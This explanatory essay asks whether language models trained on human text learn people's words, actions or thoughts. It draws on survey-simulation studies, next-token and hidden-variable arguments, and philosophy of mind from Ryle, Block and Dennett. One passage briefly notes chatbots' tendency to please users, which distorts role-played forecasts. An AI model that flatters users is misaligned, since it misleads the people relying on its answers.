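# Whether language models predict what people do or what people think

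## What human text records about people's words, actions and thoughts

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on text that people wrote, most of it from the web. Because so much of that text is about people, the program can plausibly answer a question meant for a particular person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio or a first-time voter in Lagos. Social scientists and market researchers now use such answers to forecast how real people will respond to surveys, messages and products. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call these exercises social simulations and define them as using language modelling to generate data that researchers can treat like behavioural data from human subjects.

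Language models can predict survey results with some accuracy. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rates a model as worth 20 respondents if its predicted percentages are as accurate, on average, as a random sample of 20 people. Across 961 older survey questions, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. On 250 polls from October and November 2026, after every model's training had ended, the range was 7 to 49. These results all concern survey answers, which are things people say. What else the models have learned about people depends on the training task and on what the text contains.

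### Predicting the next token

A model processes text as tokens, units that range from a single character to a whole word. At each position in a training text it computes

p(next token | text so far),

a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that the writer in fact put next. The penalty, which engineers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

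loss = −log p(token that came | text so far).

Suppose a text begins "I told the nurse I would get the flu", and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.8 of being "shot" and 0.1 of being "vaccine". If the writer's next word was "shot", the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it was "vaccine", the loss is about 2.3, and if it was a word the model had given a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the average loss over the whole body of text.

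If 70 per cent of writers continue a certain passage one way and 30 per cent another, a model that gives the first continuation probability p has an expected loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. A well-trained model therefore tends to match the frequencies in its text, including those that reflect disagreements among the writers. Its probabilities can't be read as poll results, because the writers were not drawn at random from the population. What a writer believed or did afterwards affects the loss only so far as it affects the words.

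Developers call the result of this stage a base model, and the chatbots that most people use have gone through more training. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, explains that developers usually first fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of instructions paired with good responses. Human raters then rank alternative responses, and developers train the model to favour the kind the raters prefer. After that, the output is no longer simply an estimate of how some writer would continue. Lin gives the example of a text that opens with "Mao Zedong was". A base model trained only on English would probably continue more negatively than one trained only on mainland Chinese text, while a chatbot trained for neutrality supplies a biographical fact. This further training can also make simulations of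 people less accurate. Anthis and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 is more trusting than people are, and they warn that a model trained to avoid stereotypes may assume that half of chief executives are women, when 90 per cent of Fortune 500 executives in 2024 were men. The base model is not an easy replacement, because when given the opening lines of an online questionnaire, it may write more questions instead of an answer.

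### Four things a model of people could predict

Suppose a 67-year-old woman tells a health survey interviewer in September that she will get a flu vaccine that winter, but privately doubts that it works. When winter comes, she does not get it. If anyone had asked her friends, they would have said that of course she would get the vaccine.

A person's "yes" on a survey is a self-report, a statement about her own attitudes, intentions, beliefs or past actions. A model that outputs "yes" has predicted her survey answer correctly.

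Speaking and writing are behaviour too, but "action" here means behaviour other than describing oneself, such as buying, voting, turning up for an injection or staying away from the clinic. A vaccination registry shows whether people got vaccinated, and its records can differ greatly from what people said in a survey. *Influenza Vaccination Willingness, Uptake, and Behavioral Drivers Among Adults Aged ≥60 Years* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that of 1,630 older adults in the Chinese province of Henan who said they were willing to get the vaccine, 155 got it. The gap was smaller in an American study cited in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Uptake of Influenza Vaccine*, where just over half of those who intended to get vaccinated did so.

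Her doubt is a mental state, meaning a belief, desire, intention or emotion that helps to cause behaviour, and no registry records it. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mental world as largely implicit and not directly observable, and says that the same event can produce different responses in people with different histories. Different thoughts can also lead to the same behaviour, such as not going to the clinic. When Li and colleagues asked the willing people who had not gone for their reasons, a third said they were in good health, 27 per cent named the cost and 26 per cent a lack of time. A model could predict every one of those absences and be wrong about all the reasons. The reasons themselves remain uncertain, because explanations given over the telephone are also self-reports.

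People's beliefs about others are separate from their own words, actions and thoughts, and can be wrong. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) starts from a worldwide survey in which 69 per cent of people were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43 per cent were. People can also err in the other direction, for instance by assuming that others choose more rationally than they do. The study used four models to estimate how willing people in each of 125 countries thought others were to give. Even when the prompt described a country's economy, population and climate, the estimates had almost no correlation with what people there thought. They correlated only when the prompt also included the country's real willingness. The four models were small or older, so the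 result is weak evidence about the best current ones. It does show that a model can have plenty of general knowledge about a country but lack knowledge of what people there believe about each other.

The woman said in the survey that she would go, and her friends said the same, but she had doubts and did not go. A model that outputs "she will go" matches her survey answer and her friends' answer, but not what she did or thought. A test that used only the survey would score the model as fully correct.

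When a language model predicts people well, has it learned to predict their words, their actions or their thoughts, and does success with one carry over to the others? Steve Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, made a related distinction when he commented on a large test of GPT-4 in 2026. He said that a system can predict human responses without understanding the behaviour behind them. A pollster who wants next month's percentages needs to predict what people will say and may not care why they say it. But a health department choosing between a leaflet about how well a vaccine works and a clinic with Saturday hours needs to know why people aren't getting vaccinated. Whether the model has thoughts of its own doesn't affect that choice.

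### Kinds of text

Some of the four targets appear in writing more than others. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the proportions. It sorts 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages into 24 formats, using a small classifier that imitates a large language model's labels. The formats are based on style and venue, so they match the four targets only loosely, and the collection leaves out books and private letters that never reached the web.

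Some utterances are themselves acts. Someone who posts an angry comment under a news story is taking part in a quarrel, and someone who writes an apology, a promise, a bid or an offer of goods is also doing something. Predicting the next token of such text is therefore predicting what somebody does. Comment sections and forums make up 8.3 per cent of the collection and product pages 11.5 per cent, though product pages are mostly the acts of firms.

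Other text reports actions, including news articles (9.0 per cent), memoirs, court transcripts and the narrative parts of blogs. These accounts come from people who chose to tell them and who may have misremembered or embellished what happened. Anthis and colleagues raise the general concern that internet text reflects what people say on the internet rather than what they do in the world.

Reports of thoughts are common in human text. Personal blogs, which Wettig and colleagues define as individuals' writing about their experiences and opinions, are the largest format at 22.9 per cent. Diaries and interviews also report thoughts. A model trained on such text has been trained on a very large number of sentences like "I didn't go because I thought". But these are self-reports, and bloggers, unlike diarists, have readers they may want to please.

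Fiction shows how thoughts lead to actions more openly than almost any other writing. A novelist can put the woman's yes, her doubt and her missed appointment on one page, and the reader has no grounds for disputing any of them because the character exists only in the novel. But the connection between them is the novelist's idea of how people work, so it is closer to what the friends expected than to what the registry recorded.

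Finally, edited arguments present reasons in an order meant to persuade, which is seldom the order in which the writer thought of them. Academic writing makes up 2.7 per cent of the collection, and another 6.6 per cent is professional nonfiction, which includes memoirs and obituaries as well as editorials and essays.

Developers can change these proportions substantially without meaning to. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects pages for their educational value, cuts personal blogs to 16.2 per cent and comment sections to 4.4 per cent, and raises academic writing to 9.7 per cent. Another common filter raises comment sections to 12.4 per cent. Two models of the same size may therefore have been trained on quite different records of human life.

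### What people seldom write down

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers in conversation do not usually state the obvious. People therefore mention a thing's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when its colour varies. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which get far more news coverage than motorcycle crashes even though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that how often events are described is an unreliable guide to how often they happen.

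Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models up to the size of GPT-3 and PaLM on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models overcome certain types of reporting bias. Colour is an easy case, however, because some picture book or encyclopedia on the web says that grass is green. It is harder to think of a page that records how often a given sort of person walks to the shops, or how long she hesitated before deciding not to go to the clinic. People are also likely to leave out motives that reflect badly on them. For example, someone who skipped the vaccine because she could not be bothered will more readily write that she was busy.

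A survey in and around Baltimore suggests that language models may predict everyday habits poorly. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before the survey went out. On average, the simulated residents walked a few times a week, while real residents reported walking a few times in the past month. GPT-4.1 predicted that 64 per cent of residents would report opening a window in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5 per cent did. The error was just as large for a question about where people would like to live in three years, which is a preference rather than a habit, so thin coverage of habits in the training text can explain only part of the error.

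### How researchers simulate a person

To simulate the 67-year-old woman, a researcher first gives the model a profile with her age, town, schooling and politics, and perhaps her earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. In an experiment, the researcher then adds a stimulus, such as the text of a leaflet about the vaccine. The question and its answer options come last. The model assigns a probability to each option, and a computer can draw any number of answers from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary; at low values, nearly every draw is the most likely answer.

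There are several ways to get from one profile to a population. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) skips the drawing and averages the probabilities themselves over N profiles:

share choosing r = (1/N) × Σ p(r | question, profile n).

The Moldovan profiles, for example, come from the answers of real Moldovan participants in the World Values Survey. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares two other methods. Each simulated person either picks one option, and the researcher counts the picks, or gives a percentage for every option, and the researcher averages them. To predict the result of an experiment, the researcher must also subtract the average response without the treatment from the average response with it. If 72 per cent of the simulated people say yes after reading a leaflet and 65 per cent say yes without it, the predicted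 treatment effect (the difference the leaflet makes to the average response) is 7 percentage points.

Bafna and colleagues built one simulated person for each of 1,271 real participants in the previous year's survey, using a demographic profile and that participant's answers to 258 questions. When the new questions were ranked by average answer, the simulation's ranking matched the real one fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match). But the simulated people's answers varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 among real residents. The model's low temperature setting (0.3) may account for some of that, but other researchers have reported the same problem.

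The wording of the prompt also affects which of the four targets the researcher gets. "Will you get a flu vaccine?" calls for a self-report. In *Persona Generators* (2026), the model answers three questions for each simulated person, the last of which is "What does a person like [the persona] do in this situation?" Taken literally, that is a question for the woman's friends. Anthis and colleagues suggest replacing role-play with prompts that request an expert's forecast of how others will respond, partly because a chatbot's tendency to please the user distorts such forecasts less. However, Bang and colleagues found that a panel of sixteen simulated individuals did not consistently beat a direct request for the percentages, so accuracy seems to depend little on simulating particular people, at least for national surveys.

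## The argument that text-trained models learn behaviour and not mental states

During training, a language model gets documents and no direct evidence of what their writers were thinking. People often cite this fact, as Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, notes, to argue that such a model cannot capture the purposes behind what people write. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Training rewards a model only for predicting text that people produced.
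2. Text is behaviour, and no mental state is ever a target of the prediction.
3. Many different mental states fit the same text.
4. Nothing in training picks out the true one.

Therefore the model learns how people behave, at least in writing, and not what they think.

The third premise needs little defence in this case, because the 67-year-old woman's "yes" to the survey interviewer is equally consistent with confidence in the vaccine, politeness and a wish to end the interview.

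### What training rewards

The first premise is accurate for base models, but developers now add further training stages. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety writers Yudkowsky and Soares mention training on computer-generated maths problems and on responses that another AI model judges to be good. These stages don't train models to match mental states either. A human rater's ranking is something the rater does, and a maths answer is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. The premise therefore needs only a small change, from predicting text to producing outputs that do well against some observable standard.

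Drawing a conclusion from that premise about what the model has learned is harder. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, discuss the claim that someone who prompts a model with "The capital city of the Netherlands is" is really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of the training data. They agree that the training objective is that simple, but point out that models come to represent sentences hierarchically, with phrases inside phrases, although nobody trains them to. Ordinary web pages carry no grammatical labels. If a model can learn grammar without grammatical structure as a training target, it might learn something about beliefs in the same way.

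Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction. The blog post compares models with people, who at one level of description predict their next sensation. The distinction doesn't depend on that theory of the brain, because a training objective determines which outputs get a low loss, and many different internal arrangements could produce those outputs.

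The comparison with grammar is limited, however, because a linguist can check an analysis of a sentence against the sentence itself but can't check a claim about the writer's beliefs that way. It still shows that the absence of mental states from the training targets doesn't by itself prove their absence from the model.

### Reports of thoughts

One objection to the second premise is that blogs, diaries and novels are full of thoughts. When a model predicts the words that follow "I didn't go because I thought", it seems to be predicting a thought.

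The reply is that a report of a thought is itself an utterance. Suppose a blogger didn't go to an event because she couldn't be bothered, but writes that she thought the queue would be long. The training target is what she wrote about the queue. A model that gave most of the probability to "I couldn't be bothered" would have a higher loss than one that predicted the excuse, even though it would have identified her real reason. In a novel, too, the target is what the novelist wrote, so the second premise is true.

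But people also have to learn about each other's mental states from behaviour, since nobody observes another person's belief. Van Dijk and colleagues, drawing on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, treat understanding and intention as unobservable states that people attribute to others because this helps them predict behaviour without a detailed account of the brain. Someone who believes that mental states are definite inner causes will want more than useful predictions before accepting that a particular doubt exists. Even so, children learn from what other people say and do that those people have doubts.

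A defender of the argument can answer that children can use their own minds as a guide to other people's. Children also see who is speaking, to whom and about what, and Andreas notes that models trained on text alone lack this social and perceptual context. Both differences are real and may matter a good deal, but neither is in the four premises. An argument that relies on them has to show that text can't make up for what the models lack.

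*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on a false belief task. In the usual form, someone moves an object while a character is away, and the question is where the character will look for it. Some models were sensitive to what the character would believe, and larger models were more so. None fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers, even though the models had trained on far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. The authors conclude that human reasoning about minds may depend partly on something other than the statistics of language.

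### Inferring the hidden source of a text

The fourth premise, that nothing in training picks out the true mental state, faces a more technical objection based on hidden variables. Hidden variables, such as a writer's mood or belief, shape the data without appearing in it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a text whose hidden context is "friends in a bar". In that context, "beer" and "wine" are more likely to come next than in text generally. A model that can infer the setting from the earlier words will therefore make better predictions, even if the word "bar" never appears.

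If z stands for the hidden variable, then

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | z, context) × p(z | context),

where the sum runs over all possible values of z. The first factor is the probability of the next token if a given value of z is the true one. The second is the probability of that value, given the text so far. The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any variable one cares to choose, so it doesn't show that a model carries out this calculation. What it does show is how the best possible prediction depends on the evidence about z.

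Suppose many people answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Half of them say "yes" 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, and the data contains no group labels. A model that ignores the groups gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, so its log loss is 1 bit per answer.

A model that takes account of the groups does better from the second answer on. After one "yes", the probability that the person belongs to the mostly-yes group is

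(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability that the next answer is also "yes" is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and the expected loss on that answer is −0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18, or about 0.68 bits. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Answers so far | Probability of the mostly-yes group | Probability that the next answer is "yes" | Expected loss (bits) |
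|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Yes, yes | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Yes, no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A "yes" followed by a "no" returns the model to its original prediction. Averaged over everyone, the expected loss falls from 1 bit on the first answer to 0.68 on the second and 0.59 on the third. With further answers it approaches 0.47 bits, the expected loss of a predictor that is told each person's group at the start. So training favours a model that distinguishes the two groups, even though group labels were never a target.

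Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make the point much more generally in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. If the statistical pattern of a sequence doesn't change from one position to the next, the predictions of the best possible model can't become less certain, on average, as it gets more context, and they become more certain when earlier tokens carry information about the source. This holds whatever the design of the model. They also trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on artificial sequences whose hidden states they knew. The loss at each position approached the curve they had calculated beforehand. In another example, each text comes from one of two unconnected sources, one about Harry Potter and one about Willy Wonka, and the context reveals which.

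Riechers and colleagues use the term "belief state" for a probability distribution over hidden states. The term can mislead in a discussion of minds because it describes the predictor's uncertainty about the source, which need not have any beliefs itself. Several of their sources are simple random processes with memory.

Real text also provides a weaker training signal about beliefs than a questionnaire does. Most tokens on an ordinary web page probably depend much more on grammar and topic than on what the writer privately believes, so inferring the belief may reduce the loss only slightly. A model of limited size could therefore fail to learn to make that inference.

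### A belief, a habit or a pretence

The example leaves open what distinguishes the two groups. If the questions are about vaccines, the mostly-yes group may believe that vaccines work, may have a habit of saying "yes" to whatever an interviewer asks, or may doubt vaccines but pretend otherwise to seem responsible. The numbers can be the same in all three cases, with a probability of 0.82 that the second answer is "yes" and an expected loss of 0.68 bits on that answer. A model could therefore predict the answers as well as possible and contain nothing that favours one explanation over the others.

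More text can help distinguish between explanations for the same answer. People with a habit of agreeing will tend to say "yes" even when the question is worded the other way round. The believers may recommend the vaccine to a sister, and the pretenders may complain about it on an anonymous forum. Once the explanations predict different words, a model can lower its loss by telling them apart. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that training doesn't choose between mental states that would produce the same text.

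Riechers and colleagues define this exactly. Two histories belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for every possible continuation, so a predictor loses nothing by treating them as one. Whether two mental states would be indistinguishable in this way, even with unlimited evidence, is a question of underdetermination, where the same evidence fits several incompatible accounts of its cause. In practice, the evidence is limited. A training document seldom contains both a woman's answer to an interviewer and her anonymous complaint, so even a difference in mental state that she has put in writing may not help the model's predictions.

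There is a mathematical result that seems to promise more. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, treat text as the product of hidden concepts and prove that next-token training can approximately recover them. Under their conditions, the model's internal representation of a context x is

f(x) ≈ A [log p(cᵢ | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log probability of each combination of concepts cᵢ, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. Put less formally, the representation carries the probabilities of the hidden concepts in a fairly simple form.

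An important condition is that the text must almost settle what the concepts are. The proof measures the remaining doubt by

ε = 1 − p(c* | x, y),

where c* is the most probable combination of concepts given the context x and the next token y. The approximation requires ε to be close to zero. In the questionnaire, ε is about 0.01 after two "yes" answers if the concept is simply the person's group. But if the concept is whether a mostly-yes person believes or pretends, and the two are equally common and write the same things, ε stays at 0.5 or more however many answers arrive. Liu, Gong and colleagues themselves give a speaker's intent as an example of something that can shape a sentence without showing in it. The theorem is thus a good reason to expect models to represent a text's topic or its language, and a weaker one for the private states of its writer.

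Even when the text distinguishes the groups on average, it can mislead about an individual. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, shows with a two-state model that an ideal predictor of text can become overconfident when the words so far happen to fit the wrong hidden state. In the questionnaire, one in ten of the mostly-no people begins with a "yes". The best prediction gives each of them a 0.82 probability of saying "yes" again, but the true probability for them is 0.1. The expected loss on their next answer is about 2.26 bits, compared with 0.47 for a predictor given their group. More training wouldn't correct this, because 0.82 is the correct probability across everyone who began with a "yes".

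### Language models as models of agents

Andreas accepts that models train only on text but rejects the argument's conclusion. *Language Models as Agent Models* claims that models sometimes infer "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who produced a text, and of people mentioned in it. It also claims that these representations affect what the model predicts, much as a writer's mental state affects what she writes.

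Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one writer, who includes only what he or she believes. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but an article that begins with statements from A often continues with more of them. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing who had written what. A simple classifier could then identify the type of writer with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

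Andreas describes real writing with a standard philosophical picture of action, in which people form intentions from their beliefs and desires and then act on those intentions. Some intentions lead to utterances, and only the utterances reach the training data. Suppose a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Very few people believe that rutabagas are sentient, so the model can't rely much on copies of this sentence in its training data. To continue the text plausibly, the model has to predict what else someone with that belief would be likely to believe.

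Andreas also cites an experiment on questions for which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Andreas explains the difference by an imagined author's goals. The prompts may also have elicited different styles of writing, since text that mentions professors is probably more accurate regardless of any particular professor's goals.

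The encyclopedia has the same ambiguity. Andreas designed its authors to write exactly what they believe. If an editor had ordered a third of them to use only statements from A, the articles would have been identical, and the classifier would have identified the editor's orders with 98 per cent accuracy. So the experiment shows that a network can recover a hidden property of an author from text alone, but it can't show that the property is a belief. Andreas acknowledges that this kind of learning often settles on the wrong values for hidden variables, partly because the data may not identify them. As a remedy, he suggests adding even a small number of documents with notes on what their authors believed and wanted.

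### Simulators and predictors

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed another description in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which defines a simulator as any model trained to predict some kind of data, such as text, code or images. Readers quote this definition in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, which rejects the term. To run a simulator, a computer draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Simulators* compares the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in the text, which it calls simulacra, to things that evolve under those laws. On this view, a character in a generated story may want revenge without the model wanting anything, just as a person may want revenge without the laws of physics wanting anything.

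Despite its name, this position explains little about how a model produces each token. One commenter explains that janus means a model that has learned how text develops, not one that predicts people by simulating them in detail. The position therefore does not settle whether anything inside the model corresponds to a writer's doubt. It does imply that a model can learn more than any one writer knew. In the passage that readers quote, janus writes that the structure of the world implied by all the texts together limits what a model can learn, but allows that this structure may be hard to extract.

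Yudkowsky (2023) thinks that "imitator" and "simulator" both understate a language model's task, because predicting which mistake a person will make is harder than making it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who, when asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no skill, but to give it a probability of 20 per cent in advance, from the first three words and the speaker's whole social media history, a predictor would need an extraordinarily detailed model of the speaker. On this view, the task is to model the thoughts of which the text is a "shadow". Yudkowsky accepts the hidden-variable argument in a strong form, and adds that a system trained on such a different and difficult task would be unlikely to end up thinking as humans do.

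Several readers of Yudkowsky's post dispute steps in its argument. One calls it a type error to compare the difficulty of predicting text with the difficulty of being human, because brains also predict their sensory input and could in principle keep improving at it forever. Yudkowsky replies that the post argues against a narrower claim, that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Another commenter complains that the title is about what these models are, while the argument is about what they are trained to do.

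A third objection, which matters more for the modelling of minds, is that examples of near-perfect prediction are weak evidence of what real systems will achieve. A model would have a lower loss if it could foresee "mongo" or factor any large number that appears on a web page, but that doesn't mean training will produce either ability. Only experiments can show how much a given model has inferred about the people who wrote its training text.

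### Representing a mind and working like one

Two claims are easy to confuse in this debate. The first is that a language model represents the writer's mind, meaning that something in the model varies with what the writer believes or wants and affects the prediction. The second is that the model works like the writer's mind, reaching its outputs by a similar process.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an excellent actress who studies the drunks in a bar until she can predict each of them individually. She doesn't become drunk by learning to do this, or by acting out her prediction of what one of them would do next. If she did get drunk, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a model to better predict drunk people will similarly tend to select against drunkenness in the model itself.

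People sometimes predict another person's anger by letting themselves feel a little of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only because human brains are so alike that one can serve as a template for another. A language model starts from nothing and has to learn to predict many different people, none of whom resembles it, so they see no reason to expect it to predict them in the same way. They add that reasoning under uncertainty usually means considering several possibilities at once, which is unlike being any one of the people being predicted.

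The example of the actress works best for states such as drunkenness that would interfere with prediction, but many mental processes would not. Predicting what someone who believes a bridge is closed will do requires finding the other roads into town, which the person also has to do. The model and the person could well find them in similar ways. The actress also has a mind of her own before she walks into the bar, whereas a model at the start of training has no established way of working that learning the task could leave unchanged. The example shows that good prediction doesn't require resembling the person, but not how much a model does resemble them.

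The reverse is also possible. The 67-year-old woman might have a twin who shares her doubts about the vaccine and also stays away from the clinic. The twin's mind works very much like hers, but if the sisters haven't spoken for years, the twin may have no idea what the woman thinks.

Andreas defends the claim about representation, within limits, and denies that current models are humanlike in any general sense. Yudkowsky holds that the training task calls for a model of people's thoughts, but that the resulting system probably won't think like people. These positions are much closer than their titles suggest. The four-premise argument is only about representation, so evidence that a model computes its answers strangely, or makes mistakes no person would make, doesn't support the argument's conclusion.

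The way a model works could affect its forecasts. A person predicting how a woman would feel if a clinic turned her away can imagine being turned away and use their own reaction as a guide, even if they have never read about such a case. A language model has to base its prediction on what people have written.

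## How far behaviour settles what is in a mind

Long before anyone trained a language model, philosophers disagreed about whether behaviour settles what someone thinks. Their dispute is broader than the premise that many mental states fit the same text, because it concerns everything a person does or would do. The question is whether two people who would act and speak alike in every possible situation could still have different thoughts. If not, a system that predicted everything a person does or would do would contain enough information to determine what she thinks.

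### Ryle's dispositions and Putnam's actors

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that mental words describe dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. On his account, to call glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily, not to name a hidden condition that causes it to break. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, explains that on Ryle's approach, to say someone is in pain is likewise to say what they would do in certain circumstances. The 67-year-old woman's doubt about the flu vaccine would then consist of such things as putting off the appointment, hesitating when her sister asks about it and nodding at a sceptical article. For someone who knew all this, there would be no further fact to learn about whether she really doubted.

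On Ryle's account, we can know minds from the outside, but this is of limited help to a system that has learned only from text. The woman's disposition includes staying away from the clinic as well as what she says and writes. A model that predicted her words perfectly but her actions badly would capture only part of her doubt.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected that a single mental state has no behaviour of its own, because what someone does also depends on her other beliefs and desires. In Block's example, someone who wants an ice cream cone won't take one she is offered if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if she would hate to owe the favour. So nobody can list the behaviour that makes up one desire without mentioning other mental states. Similarly, a woman who doubts a vaccine will still go to get it if she cares more about pleasing her daughter.

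If behaviour comes from combinations of mental states, different combinations might produce the same behaviour. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors, the super-super-spartans, who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. We can also imagine perfect pretenders, who feel nothing but behave exactly as if they were in pain. Block accepts that such cases refute the dispositional account of pain, and that the standard objections together refute the same account of belief and desire.

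Putnam's example is about the meaning of the word "pain", and it gives no evidence that there are people who feel pain but never show it. Real people hide their pain for a time and from some people, and a doctor or a husband often finds out. Someone who wants to forecast behaviour needs to know how often and how thoroughly people conceal things, and can't learn that from a thought experiment.

### Block's lookup table

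A perfect pretence of intelligence is harder to imagine than a perfect pretence of pain, because keeping it up would seem to require intelligence. Block describes a machine that could do this without intelligence, by which he means thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He argues against a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The refined version drops the judge, who may be gullible or prejudiced, and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

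To build the machine, a very large team of programmers considers every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. The number of strings is finite because English has a finite number of words. The team keeps the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and stores them in the machine. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write them as a particular person would, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

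Block's machine passes any conversational test that lasts up to an hour, because its list has a sensible reply to everything the judge could type. A longer test only requires a longer list. Yet Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant but are no evidence of the player's own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a position he calls psychologism.

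*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Block had considered some ways the machine's behaviour might differ from an intelligent person's. The machine can't discuss this morning's news unless the programmers update its list, but an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't discuss it either. The machine would also fail a test that outlasted its list, but no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

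A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes 10¹⁵ as an arbitrary figure for the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the number of possible strings is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and for that purpose a machine that is merely possible in logic will do. The reply works against the claim he had in mind. It says much less about the systems that people actually build, which have to produce their replies with limited storage and also have to deal with sentences that nobody has put on a list.

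Block reports that Daniel Dennett proposed adding this limit to the definition, so that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without its search growing explosively. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the definition now includes a condition on what happens inside the system.

The limit matters for language models too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The network usually produced legal moves, although the game has far too many possible positions for it to memorise. A separate classifier used the network's internal activity to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Like the network that Andreas trained on an imaginary encyclopedia,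 Othello-GPT came to represent something that was never explicit in its training data. However, Othello is an unusually favourable case because the sequence of moves exactly determines the position on the board.

Block also describes devices that need no list. One predicts what a person will do by calculating the path of every particle in the body, and another does it by simulating the neurons. A third deduces the person's response from a psychological theory and a description of their current mental states. Block suggests, more tentatively than he does for the lookup table, that even this third device would simulate the person's thoughts without thinking them.

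The lookup table and the psychological device both produce the replies Aunt Bertha would give, but they are very different models of her, even if neither can think. The psychological device contains an explicit description of her beliefs, while the lookup table contains only sentences. A researcher who knew only that the replies were right couldn't tell which of the two had produced them.

### Dennett's real patterns

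People constantly predict each other's behaviour by asking what it would make sense to do, given the beliefs and desires they attribute to each other. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he points out that anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, while predicting this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals through his nerves would be hopelessly difficult. Dennett argues that predictions based on beliefs and desires succeed because there is a pattern in what people do, and that beliefs are real because talk about beliefs captures that pattern.

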